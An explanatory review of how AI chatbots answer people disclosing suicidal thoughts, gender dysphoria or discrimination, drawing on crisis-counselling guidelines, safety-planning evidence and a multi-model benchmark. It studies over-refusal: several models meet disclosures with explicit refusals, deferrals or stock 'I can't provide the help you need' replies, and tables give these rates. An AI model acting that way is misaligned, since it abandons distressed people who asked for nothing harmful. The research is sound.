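# How Language Models Respond When People Disclose Suicidal Thoughts, Gender Dysphoria or Discrimination

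## Disclosures, requests and the kinds of reply

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to reply to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Among other things, people use them to say things they find hard to tell anyone. Some write that they think about ending their lives, which clinicians call suicidal ideation whether or not the person has a plan or intends to act. Others write that they hurt themselves without wanting to die (non-suicidal self-injury), that they are distressed by a mismatch between their gender identity and their sex assigned at birth (gender dysphoria), or that an employer rejected them because of who they are. A personal disclosure is a message in which someone describes their own distress or experience, whether or not they ask for anything.

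A chatbot's answer can matter a great deal because sometimes nobody else will give one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Cost and waiting lists keep some away, and others stay silent because they fear that telling a professional will get them hospitalized against their will. A chatbot is available at any hour and does not seem to judge.

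People talked to machines about their troubles before language models existed. ELIZA, a program of the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist in typed text, and *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* places it first in a line that leads to Siri, Cortana and Alexa. In 2016 *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a test of how phone assistants answered people who brought them such troubles. Two years later, *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* reported that Siri answered sadness with a few platitudes, some of which could sound flippant, and answered fuller accounts of a stressful situation only by saying that it did not understand. Search engines, meanwhile, had settled on showing a crisis number above the results. These systems mostly gave one fixed answer to one input. A present-day chatbot can respond to the details and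 continue the conversation for weeks, and Saltz and Leibowicz observe that people form lasting bonds with it before, during and after a crisis. Unlike a crisis notice above search results, which interrupts nothing, one shown in the middle of a conversation can end it.

### How many people disclose

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied this by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people a week.

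OpenAI also counted messages, using a wider definition, and reported that 0.05% contain explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) mixes the two definitions when it states that 0.15% of users express planning or intent explicitly or implicitly. The user figure leaves out people who only hint, and people who say plainly that they would rather not wake up but have no plan. Therefore, 1.2 million is probably too low as a count of everyone who discloses suicidal ideation to ChatGPT. It also does not cover disclosures of discrimination or gender dysphoria.

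The 0.15% estimate could also be too high, because false alarms can inflate counts of rare events. OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations in real traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of planning or intent, and that the system finds 120 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 99,850 users, it raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the 220 people it flags were flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it does not publish how often the system raises false alarms or misses real cases, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for these errors. It calls the analysis initial and warns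 that the estimates may change materially.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) again describes such conversations as rare but doesn't give a new figure for their share of use. The October 2025 estimate is best read as an order of magnitude for one company's product. It suggests that around a million people a week have these conversations, which make up a tiny fraction of all use.

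### Telling and asking

Someone who writes "I don't want to be here any more" is making a disclosure and has asked for nothing. Someone who asks for self-harm instructions and says nothing about themselves is requesting dangerous information. A person can also do both at once, for example by describing a terrible month and then asking for those instructions. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how eight language models answer posts about suicide and self-harm, separates disclosing from requesting because the two have different purposes and call for different responses. Many disclosures do include a request, but most of these requests are harmless, such as how to tell a sister or what happens when someone calls a helpline.

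Real messages are often less clear than invented ones. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said it sorts its test messages into three groups: those with clear risk, those that are plainly benign (such as a question about suicide prevention research) and those with unclear intent. The unclear group includes fiction, claimed research and indirect expressions of distress.

Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. OpenAI's May 2026 post notes that an ordinary-looking request may read very differently after signs of distress. The request is then half of a mixed message, and the other half may be forty messages back or in a different conversation. To address this, OpenAI had a separate model write short, temporary notes on earlier safety-relevant context, which ChatGPT can use when a serious concern arises. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can also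 move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation, so an alarming message an hour ago does not determine what the present one means.

Developers train models to refuse certain messages to keep them from giving harmful help. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions and to shift to supportive language instead. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, call refusals "deliberately designed safety instruments", unlike faults such as hallucination (stating false things as fact). Refusal serves its purpose when a user requests dangerous information, because there is something to withhold.

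A plain disclosure contains no request for a model to refuse. But it may use the same words as a dangerous request, and refusing a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Goel and colleagues argue that refusing to engage with someone who discloses suicidal ideation can itself be a safety failure. Saltz and Leibowicz make a similar argument about chatbots that cut off a conversation and so, in effect, abandon a person in crisis. Ni and Yang call the resulting harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm", a concept they propose in a viewpoint article without new data.

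Stopping early has some merit. OpenAI admitted in an August 2025 post that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as an exchange grows. The model may point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent and then, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. Ending the conversation at the first mention prevents this. Saltz and Leibowicz also report a concern from the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media that a warm tone feels helpful while delaying help from a human. Both are good reasons to distrust long, unsupervised conversations with a person at risk, but much weaker reasons to turn away a first message that asks for nothing.

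When a message combines a disclosure of distress with a request for self-harm instructions, a reply can withhold the instructions and still respond to the distress. Goel and colleagues accept that requests for such instructions may warrant firm limits, but hold that these "need not extend to the surrounding disclosure of distress". OpenAI describes a similar aim, called safe completion, in which the model declines the unsafe part of a message and helps with the rest as far as it safely can.

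### Four kinds of reply

The table gives four replies to a post written late at night: "I lost my job in March and I still leave the house every morning so my brother won't find out. Some nights I hope I just don't wake up." The post and the replies are invented. The number 988 reaches the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States.

| Kind of reply | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
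| Explicit refusal | States that the model cannot or will not respond to the message | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this. You can call or text 988." |
| Deferral | Sends the person to someone else, or disclaims ability, without engaging with what they wrote | "Please talk to a therapist or someone you trust. You can call or text 988 at any time." |
| Generic non-engagement | Offers reassurance that could follow almost any message | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. You are stronger than you know, and things will get better." |
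| Engaged response | Takes up the specifics of the disclosure, with or without a referral | "Keeping this from your brother every morning since March sounds exhausting, and lonely. When you hope you won't wake up, are you also thinking about ending your life? You can call or text 988 tonight. If it would help, we could also work out how to tell him." |

Three of the four replies contain the same hotline number, so the number alone is very little help in telling what kind of reply the person got. The deferral gives the number instead of responding to the job, the brother or the nights, while the engaged response does both. Pointing a person to a hotline, an emergency service or other human help is called a crisis referral, and Saltz and Leibowicz conclude from clinical practice that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself.

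The four kinds of reply follow the scheme of Goel and colleagues, who needed rules strict enough for a language model to sort thousands of replies. The judging model first sets aside unusable output, such as garbled text or a sentence repeated in a loop. It then checks for any statement that the responding model cannot or will not help. A reply with such a statement is an explicit refusal, even if a hotline number follows. The judging model then checks whether the remaining replies engage with the specifics. Those that do are classed as engaged, however many referrals they also contain. The rest are deferrals if they refer the person elsewhere or disclaim expertise, and generic non-engagement otherwise.

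A reply counts as engagement only if it responds to what the person described or feels. Naming a detail from the post is not enough, so "I'm sorry about your job" would not count. "I'm here to listen" does not count as a referral, because it doesn't direct the person to anyone else.

An engaged response can still be a bad one. The reply "Your brother probably is better off not knowing" responds to the specifics of the post but makes the person's isolation worse. Goel and colleagues therefore score quality separately, with a checklist of faults that includes stigma, wrong information, agreement with harmful beliefs and inattention to signs of danger. The response risk is the share of replies with at least one such fault, and it can be high even for a model that rarely refuses.

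Researchers define refusal differently. Tang and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed professionals and people who use chatbots for mental health support, count any case in which a model openly or implicitly fails to engage in a way that meets the person's expectations in context. That includes a courteous reply that changes the subject. Under this definition, the same reply could be a refusal for one person but not for another. The definition suits interviews about what refusal feels like, but the rules of Goel and colleagues work better for counting refusals because an outsider can apply them without knowing what the person had hoped for. Refusal rates from the two approaches should not be compared.

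### The layers of a chatbot product

The language model is one of several components that determine what a user sees. A classifier, usually a small model that scans text for signs of risk, may read the user's message first. OpenAI says it re-routes some sensitive conversations to safer models at this stage. The main model then writes a reply, which depends partly on training, in which developers reward answers they consider appropriate, and partly on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Another classifier can check the finished reply and block it. Finally, the interface may add its own notice. On Claude.ai, this is a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory covering more than 170 countries. Anthropic's help page says some users may also see an offer to write a short digital safety plan. Under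 Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also appears for people asking how to help someone else and for fiction that centres on suicide, so its appearance does not mean that the system has judged the user to be at risk.

These layers make it hard to generalize about how "a chatbot" responds. A person may see a refusal that the main model didn't write, because a filter blocked the model's reply. Someone who uses the same model through another company's app may see no banner, since each app has its own interface. Meta, for example, leaves it to outside developers to switch on the safeguards around its Llama models. Researchers often send posts straight to a model and read only the text that comes back. Anthropic ran its own published tests without Claude's system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. Tests like these can count a reply as lacking any crisis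 referral when a user of the finished product would have seen a helpline number beside it.

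## What guidelines for supportive response ask for

Crisis counselors, emergency clinicians and disaster workers have long had rules for responding to people in distress. Those rules are the best available standard for judging a chatbot's reply, but they need some adapting because they were written for human listeners, and a few of the steps require a telephone, a supervisor or physical presence.

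Most of the standard for responding to suicidal ideation comes from three sources. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets binding rules for counselors at the 988 Lifeline, a network of US crisis centers, and a supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains them. *Psychological First Aid* (2006), from the National Child Traumatic Stress Network and the US National Center for PTSD, is a field guide for helpers in the hours and days after a disaster. *Safety Planning Intervention* (Stanley and Brown, 2012) describes a technique for getting through a suicidal crisis.

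A campaign called #BeThe1To gives the general public a shorter version: ask, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. One of the campaign's developers says in Behavioral Health Link's *Suicide Prevention Month* that it rests on the basics every crisis counselor learns.

### Suicidal thoughts, step by step

The guidelines put acknowledgment first. The 988 Lifeline asks counselors for "active engagement", which means building enough of an alliance with the person to work on safety together. It also considers this necessary for assessing risk accurately. *Psychological First Aid* likewise makes contact and engagement the first of its eight core actions, and it warns helpers not to assume they know what someone has been through or press for details. In writing, acknowledgment means responding to something the person said in a way that recognizes how serious it is.

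Counselors must then ask directly about suicide in every conversation, even if the caller hasn't brought it up. They can choose the wording, but they have to find out whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The 988 Lifeline recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. Asking about the past few days lets someone who isn't ready to talk about tonight start with an earlier night. Asking about self-harm today shows whether it is safe to keep talking. Delay can be dangerous. The National LGBTQIA+ Health Education Center cites a study of people who had attempted suicide, in which nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first current thought of suicide and the attempt.

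The Lifeline says its rule of asking about suicide in every conversation suits a service that exists to prevent suicide. A chatbot has no reason to ask someone who only wants a recipe, but the question is meant for remarks like hoping not to wake up. The person could be exhausted or close to planning suicide, and a listener can't tell which from the remark alone.

If the answer is yes, the counselor assesses four things: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire is the wish to die and the pain behind it. Intent includes any plan or preparation. Capability includes access to means, and buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as a friend, a child or a promise for next week. The 988 Lifeline describes risk as imminent when someone wants and intends to die, is capable of acting, and could do so very soon. In the invented post from the previous section, the writer is hiding a lost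 job from a brother and some nights hopes not to wake up. That hope is a kind of desire, but the writer's intent and capability are unknown. The brother might be a buffer, or he might be the person whose judgment the writer fears most.

Questions about means of suicide help keep the means out of the person's reach, though they can look alarming in a chat log. The listener needs to know whether the person could get to the means tonight and who might take charge of them for a while, but doesn't need to describe or compare methods.

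All of these guidelines include listening. In the middle phase of a 988 Lifeline call, the counselor listens to the person's account, clarifies what is missing and only then works on a plan. Listening without judging doesn't require agreement. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared several brief interventions, including Psychological First Aid and safety planning, in order to write better refusals for language models. It found that the interventions share a few principles, among them acknowledging the person without endorsing the request and preserving the person's ability to choose. Without nods or silence, a text reply can only show listening by not lecturing, not arguing the person out of their feelings and not consoling them before they have finished.

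Counselors should start with the least invasive measure that will keep the person safe. Under the 988 Lifeline policy, they send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when a person at imminent risk can't or won't help keep themselves safe, or when an attempt is already under way. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive could have worked. Mental Health Minnesota, a member center, says in its *988 Policies and Procedures* that it aims to give people a chance to "take control of their own situation" before involving anyone else. By this standard, a chatbot that tells everyone who mentions suicidal ideation to call emergency services skips most of what counselors are expected to do first. *Risk and Refusal* makes similar distinctions for models in a three-level protocol that Goel and colleagues developed with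 clinicians.

In the remaining steps, the helper connects the person to people and services that can provide ongoing support, then checks in later. Penn State PRO Wellness' *988*, a one-page version of the five public steps, asks friends and relatives to keep their promises to connect and to text or call after the immediate crisis. Crisis centers also offer follow-up at the end of a call.

### Whether asking does harm

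Many people avoid asking directly about suicide because they fear the question will plant the idea. Ethics committees have had the same worry about research, so researchers have tested whether asking has that effect.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which participants answered questions about suicide or were exposed to other suicide-related content. Suicidal ideation fell slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = −0.13). The odds of suicidal behavior were also lower among people exposed to such content (odds ratio 0.714). If 10 in 100 people in a comparison group later engaged in suicidal behavior, about 7 in 100 of those exposed would do so.

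The evidence that asking about suicide does no harm is firmer than the evidence that it helps. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* breaks down the results, which cover 13,192 participants. The fall in ideation comes from four samples that researchers measured before and after exposure, and people who enter a study at a low point often feel better later anyway. In the seven samples with an unexposed comparison group, exposure made no difference to ideation. The lower rate of attempts comes from comparisons between groups, but in only four samples. Adolescents' ideation fell about twice as much as adults', but that result depends on 89 adolescents in a single sample.

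*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and likewise found no significant harm from the assessment itself. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicide-related behavior, distress or non-suicidal self-injury, but wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated screening of children aged 8 to 12, who may be more suggestible, was not associated with harm, whether or not they had a history of suicidal thoughts.

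These reviews searched the same fairly small literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent results would be. The participants were also in approved studies, where someone had probably planned what to do if the questions upset them. A chatbot conversation has no such plan unless the chatbot's reply provides one. Still, none of this is a reason for a model to avoid the question, since avoiding it leaves the person's risk unknown.

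The wording of a question about suicidal thoughts can bias the answer. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* examined real visits, in which 35 psychiatrists assessed suicidal ideation on 83 occasions and primary care doctors on another six. Patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when the wording favoured a "no", as in "You're not thinking of harming yourself?" A model that replies "I hope you aren't thinking of doing anything" also favours a "no", and does so without asking a question.

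### Safety planning and its evidence

Emergency departments have traditionally assessed suicidal patients and referred them elsewhere for treatment. Stanley and Brown object that many never reach the care they are referred to. In the studies they cite, between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or dropped out very quickly. They also note that suicidal crises tend to be short and to come and go, so getting through the next stretch helps a person considerably. They propose a written plan that a clinician and patient make together in 20 to 45 minutes and that the patient keeps for the next crisis.

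The table shows its six parts, with entries from their example, a 28-year-old father who had lost his grandfather and then his job.

| Part of the plan | What it is for | Some of the patient's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Recognizing that a crisis is starting | Feeling worthless, urges to drink, intense arguments with his girlfriend |
| Coping alone | Distraction that needs nobody else | Playing the guitar, watching sports, working out |
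| People and places that distract | Company, without having to reveal the crisis | A cousin, a coffee shop, an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting |
| People to ask for help | Telling someone about the crisis | His mother, his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor |
| Professionals and agencies | Help when the earlier parts fail | His psychiatrist, the local hospital, the national lifeline |
| Safer surroundings | Less access to anything dangerous | No alcohol at home |

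The patient works down the list until something helps, but anyone who feels unable to stay safe even briefly should go straight to emergency care. Clinicians bring up means of suicide last, because people discuss them more willingly once they can see other ways to cope. Stanley and Brown want someone else to store the most dangerous means, since the patient's risk could increase if they handled them. They also advise the clinician and patient to decide together whom to tell. A friend who is good company may not be the right person to tell about suicidal thoughts, and a relative whom a teenager constantly fights with probably isn't.

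Stanley and Brown consider it essential that the safety plan use the patient's own words. They argue that a list of coping strategies a clinician draws up alone is unlikely to help, because the clinician doesn't know what engages that particular person. A chatbot that answers a disclosure with "take a walk, listen to music, call a friend" produces the same kind of list. The list may look like a safety plan, but nobody has asked the person what they would actually do.

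They warn just as firmly against the "no-suicide contract", in which a patient promises not to kill themselves. "Promise me you'll be safe tonight" is an informal version. They found no evidence that these contracts prevent suicidal behavior, though they may calm the clinician. A patient who has promised may also hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician.

The trial evidence for safety planning is encouraging for adults, with complications. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, randomized 800 people in two US jails who in the past month had attempted suicide or had suicidal ideation with intent, and analyzed the 655 who returned to the community. Everyone got monitoring and emergency referral. One group also got a planning session in jail, and the same clinician aimed to phone each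 person four to eight times over six months. That group had 42% fewer suicide events over the year, averaging 1.82 per person against 3.11 in the comparison group. Suicide events included attempts, preparatory acts, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths.

Nearly equal shares of the two groups went the whole year without a suicide event, 45% with planning and 47% without. The difference in averages comes from people with ten or more events, who made up 3.5% of the planning group and 8.6% of the other. Planning seems to have helped some people with repeated crises have fewer of them, without much increasing the number who had none. Weeks of suicidal ideation did not differ significantly either (10.4 against 12.9), roughly as expected from a tool for surviving suicidal thoughts. The trial can't separate the effect of the written plan from that of the phone calls, and Brown, one of the trial's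 authors, co-developed the method.

An earlier meta-analysis of six studies with 3,536 adults estimated that safety planning-type interventions reduced suicidal behavior by 43%, but four of the six studies had a high risk of bias. In a 2022 letter, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, the psychiatrist Allan House called the meta-analysis's conclusion "too sanguine" and asked for better studies of an approach that "it is tempting to support on grounds of common sense". The reviewers answered in an *Authors' reply* that his points mattered but did not change their overall conclusions.

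There is much less evidence for teenagers. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, could pool only five studies with 619 participants, and found no reduction in ideation or attempts. The risk ratio for attempts was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 8.88, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. In all the adult studies behind the 43% figure, a clinician delivered the intervention face to face. The evidence therefore supports a chatbot encouraging someone to make a plan with a human, but there is very little evidence about plans made with the chatbot.

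### Discrimination, and whose explanation counts

Someone who writes that a landlord turned them away because of their religion may not be in danger. Acknowledging, listening and connecting still apply, but the main risk is that the reply will express disbelief.

The World Health Organization's 2014 clinical handbook on violence against women teaches health workers to respond in five steps: listen, inquire about needs and concerns, validate, enhance safety, and support. Validating means showing the person that the listener understands and believes them. The handbook concerns partner and sexual violence, but people who report discrimination also often expect others to deny or minimize what happened. *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life* (2007), by the psychologist Derald Wing Sue and colleagues, describes how people who object to a racial slight are told they have overreacted. A listener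 who asks someone reporting discrimination "Are you sure it wasn't your references?" adds another denial of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that such responses damage the relationship with a helper. Owen, Tao and colleagues (2014) surveyed 120 clients from racial and ethnic minorities at a university counseling center. Just over half reported a slight of this kind from their own therapist, and clients who perceived more of them rated the working relationship lower. This finding is consistent with the advice, but it is a correlation, and unhappy clients may be more likely to notice slights.

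A listener can believe someone's account of discrimination without deciding whether the law was broken. This matters because the listener has heard only one side. The landlord might have had another reason, and a chatbot that calls every refusal illegal could send someone into a hopeless complaint. In Britain, the Macpherson inquiry (1999) into the murder of Stephen Lawrence told police to treat as racist any incident that the victim or anyone else perceives as racist. This determines how officers record and investigate the incident, but a court still needs proof. A listener can likewise say "Being turned away like that, right after he asked where you pray, would leave most people shaken and angry" without commenting on the law.

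If the person wants to act, proof becomes relevant, and it is kind to ask about dates, messages and witnesses because a complaint may depend on them. But the listener has to find out first whether the person wants that. Some people want to file a complaint, some want help deciding whether to tell their family, and others want to be angry for a while with someone who won't argue.

The opposite fault is to explain too much. If a gay man writes that his workload is crushing him and mentions his boyfriend in passing, a well-meaning listener might say how hard it must be to face prejudice every day, though he never mentioned prejudice. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, accept that discrimination and stigma harm mental health across a population, but point out that population averages do not establish why a particular person is distressed. A reply makes an identity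 attribution when it claims that a person's identity causes their distress and the person has not said so, even if the reply is warm in tone.

Psychiatry's standard way around this is the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions that the American Psychiatric Association included in its diagnostic manual in 2013. Before offering their own account, clinicians ask the patient to describe the problem in their own words and explain what they think is causing it. Only later do they ask which parts of the patient's background or identity matter most to the patient, and then whether any of those affect the problem, to which "no" is an acceptable answer. The same order works for a chatbot. If someone has mentioned an identity and its link to their distress is unclear, the chatbot can ask about the link, or leave it alone and respond to what the person said.

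The rule also protects people who do describe prejudice. When a woman says her manager passed her over because she is Black, a listener who proposes other causes departs from her own account. This breaks the rule as clearly as inventing prejudice to explain the situation of the man with too much work.

### Gender dysphoria

Clinical and crisis organizations recommend much the same listening for someone who describes gender dysphoria, with a few additions. The Trevor Project, a US crisis organization for LGBTQ young people, advises using the name and pronouns a person gives, avoiding intrusive questions about their body, and never telling others about their identity without permission. Suggesting that a teenager talk to their parents, which is ordinary advice for most unhappy teenagers, can be dangerous if the parents don't know about their identity and would throw them out. It is better to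 ask whether there is an adult they feel safe with.

Using a person's chosen name may affect their mental health. Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) studied 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming young people and found that those who could use their chosen name in more settings reported less depression and suicidal ideation. The link held after the researchers adjusted for social support, though a generally kinder environment could still explain part of it.

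Clinicians also warn against attributing all of a trans person's problems to gender. The American Psychological Association's 2015 guidelines on transgender and gender-nonconforming clients ask psychologists to understand how a mental health concern "may or may not be related" to gender identity. For example, a trans student who can't sleep before exams may just be worried about the exams.

The agreement does not extend to medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria. The dispute is chiefly about puberty blockers, which pause puberty, and estrogen or testosterone later on. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health's 2022 standards support these treatments for adolescents who meet set criteria after careful assessment. The 2024 Cass Review, led by pediatrician Hilary Cass for England's National Health Service, judged the evidence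 of benefit weak and recommended using blockers only in research and extreme caution about hormones before 18. Finland and Sweden had already narrowed access. More than twenty US states ban the treatments for minors, and the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in June 2025.

Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor, since most studies follow treated patients without a good comparison group. Supporters of access to treatment argue that waiting can also do harm, because puberty brings changes no one can fully reverse. They add that doctors treat children on uncertain evidence in other fields too, and they point to patients who report feeling better. Critics argue that uncertainty should weigh more heavily when the patient is 13 and the treatment may affect fertility and bone density, and that some young people's dysphoria might ease without treatment. They would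 try psychological support first. Each side thinks the other's approach puts children at greater risk.

Very little of the support described here depends on settling the dispute over medical treatment for young people with gender dysphoria. A listener doesn't need a view on puberty blockers to ask a 15-year-old whether they are thinking about suicide, or what was worst about today. The dispute matters when the young person asks whether treatment would help. An honest listener then says that specialists disagree, explains why, and suggests a clinician who can assess them, without promising relief or scaring them off.

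Names are a harder case, at least with children. The Cass Review describes social transition, meaning a change of name, pronouns or clothing to live as another gender, as an active intervention, and recommends early clinical advice for families of young children who are considering it. The Trevor Project treats using someone's name as basic respect. The issue comes up less in a typed conversation, because replies mostly address the person as "you". Using the name a person signs with during a chat doesn't commit anyone to treatment, though some critics would still see it as taking a side.

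Whatever listeners think of the dispute over puberty blockers, they should not tell a young person that going without treatment is likely to lead to suicide. In July 2024 Louis Appleby, the British government's adviser on suicide prevention, examined figures from the gender clinic at London's Tavistock trust. He found no support for claims that restricting blockers had caused a large rise in suicides, and he warned that the way people were making those claims online was dangerous.

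### One reply, sentence by sentence

The following reply to the writer who lost a job in March follows the steps for suicidal ideation and assumes the writer is in the United States.

| Sentence | Step |
|---|---|
| "Since March you've been acting out a working day so your brother won't find out, and some nights you hope you won't wake up." | Acknowledge |
| "That's a lot to carry with nobody knowing." | Acknowledge, without judging the secrecy |
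| "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" | Ask directly |
| "Have you done anything to hurt yourself today?" | Ask about immediate safety |
| "If you have, please call 911 now." | Help the person stay safe |
| "If you haven't, tell me as much as you like about what those nights are like." | Listen, and begin to gauge the risk |
| "You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained counselor." | Connect to a service |
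| "Is there anyone, your brother or somebody else, you'd want near you tonight?" | Connect to people, and look for buffers |

The reply doesn't urge the writer to confess to the brother, who might not take it well. It doesn't offer job-hunting advice yet or predict that things will improve. It also doesn't ask about plan or means, because those questions depend on whether the writer says they are having thoughts of suicide. If they say yes, the next message should ask whether they have thought about how or when, whether they mean to act on it, and whether anything they might use is within reach. If it is, it would be natural to ask next who could look after it for now.

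A crisis counselor wouldn't send eight sentences with three questions at once, and would probably stop after the first question and wait. A chatbot has a reason to say more, because the person may close the window and never write again. If they do, they will at least have seen the number and the suggestion to ask somebody over. But a long first reply can feel like a form to fill in.

However well a chatbot words its replies, it can't see whether the person is hurt, drunk or crying, stay with them until morning, or remove anything dangerous from the house. A counselor who answers texts for the 988 Lifeline has the same limits, but can consult a supervisor during the exchange, request an ambulance, and confirm that someone reached the person. Lifeline policy requires crisis centers to seek that confirmation after every emergency dispatch.

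Chatbots also fall short on follow-up. A friend can call a few days later, and a crisis center can arrange to do the same, but a chatbot usually waits for the person to write first. It can suggest that they come back tomorrow or help them choose someone who will check on them. If they don't return, an ordinary chatbot doesn't send anyone to find out why.

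## How models answer disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm

Most current models answer when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, and outright refusals now come mostly from a few small or older models. More often, models respond to the person but miss the danger, or offer sympathy but leave out some of the help they should give.

### Refusal and response risk on single posts

In October 2026, Goel and colleagues published the most detailed count of refusals. They used real posts, with 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community where people with suicidal thoughts support each other; 1,500 from a collection of social media posts for training self-harm detectors; and 243 from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm. Eight models answered each post under four conditions. In the baseline, the model got only the post and a short instruction to be a helpful, empathetic assistant and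 reply with kindness. The other three conditions tested possible remedies by adding labels describing the distress in the post (such as loneliness), a response protocol written with clinicians, or both.

Two LLM judges, both using OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, scored the replies with the model and condition hidden. One classified each reply as an explicit refusal, a deferral, generic non-engagement or an engaged response. The other applied RubRIX, a list of 29 yes-or-no questions about faults in a reply. Some of the researchers had written RubRIX for chatbots that advise family caregivers, and the team reworded it for people seeking support. Four questions cover inattention, such as missing signs of suicide risk or abuse. Six cover bias and stigma, seven cover wrong information, and five cover uncritical agreement with harmful beliefs. The other seven cover "epistemic arrogance", which includes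 diagnosing with confidence and failing to state a chatbot's limits.

The table gives the baseline results for the Reddit posts, as percentages of replies. "Any refusal" adds deferrals and generic non-engagement to explicit refusals.

| Model | Explicit refusal | Any refusal | Response risk | Inattention | Wrong information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 9.2 | 21.5 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
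| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | 12.9 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 3.3 | 39.4 | 37.7 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2 | 1.5 | 26.5 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.7 | 43.6 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 0.4 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

Most of the refusals came from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, small models from Microsoft and Meta. Both refused more often on the X posts (28.4% and 18.9%, respectively), where GPT-4o-mini refused 7.0% of the time. No other model had a refusal rate above 3% on any of the three datasets. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since MedGemma-1.5-4B is about as small as Phi-4-mini and almost never refused.

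MedGemma, which Google built for medical uses, also had the highest response risk, although a ranking by refusal rate would have placed it among the best. In the invented post described earlier, someone hides a lost job from a brother and some nights hopes not to wake up. The reply "Pretending to go to work every day must be draining. Shall we look at your CV?" counts as engaged because it takes up the specifics, but the second judge should flag it for inattention because it ignores the hope of not waking up. Inattention was the most common fault in seven of the eight models. The exception was Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had the lowest response risk and gave wrong information slightly more often than it was inattentive. Stigma hardly appeared.

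A refusal is not automatically a fault under RubRIX. On the X posts, Phi-4-mini refused 28.4% of the time, but the judge flagged only 23.5% of its replies, so at least 4.9% of its replies were refusals with no recorded fault. If turning someone away is itself harmful, as the researchers argue, response risk understates the harm from models that refuse. It may overstate the harm from other models, because one missing caveat counts as much as ignoring a suicide plan. The researchers don't report how often their judges agreed with clinicians on these posts, so the gaps between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

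### Stock replies

GPT-4o-mini never refused explicitly in that study's baseline. But in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), it often answered people in crisis with an apology and "I can't provide the help you need", followed by general encouragement to see a professional. That response is an explicit refusal under Goel and colleagues' definitions.

The two teams used different messages, which may explain part of the contrast. Goel and colleagues also told the model to be empathetic and kind, while Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent the message with no instruction. One sentence of instruction may be enough to turn a stock refusal into a reply. If so, the models in the table would refuse more often without it.

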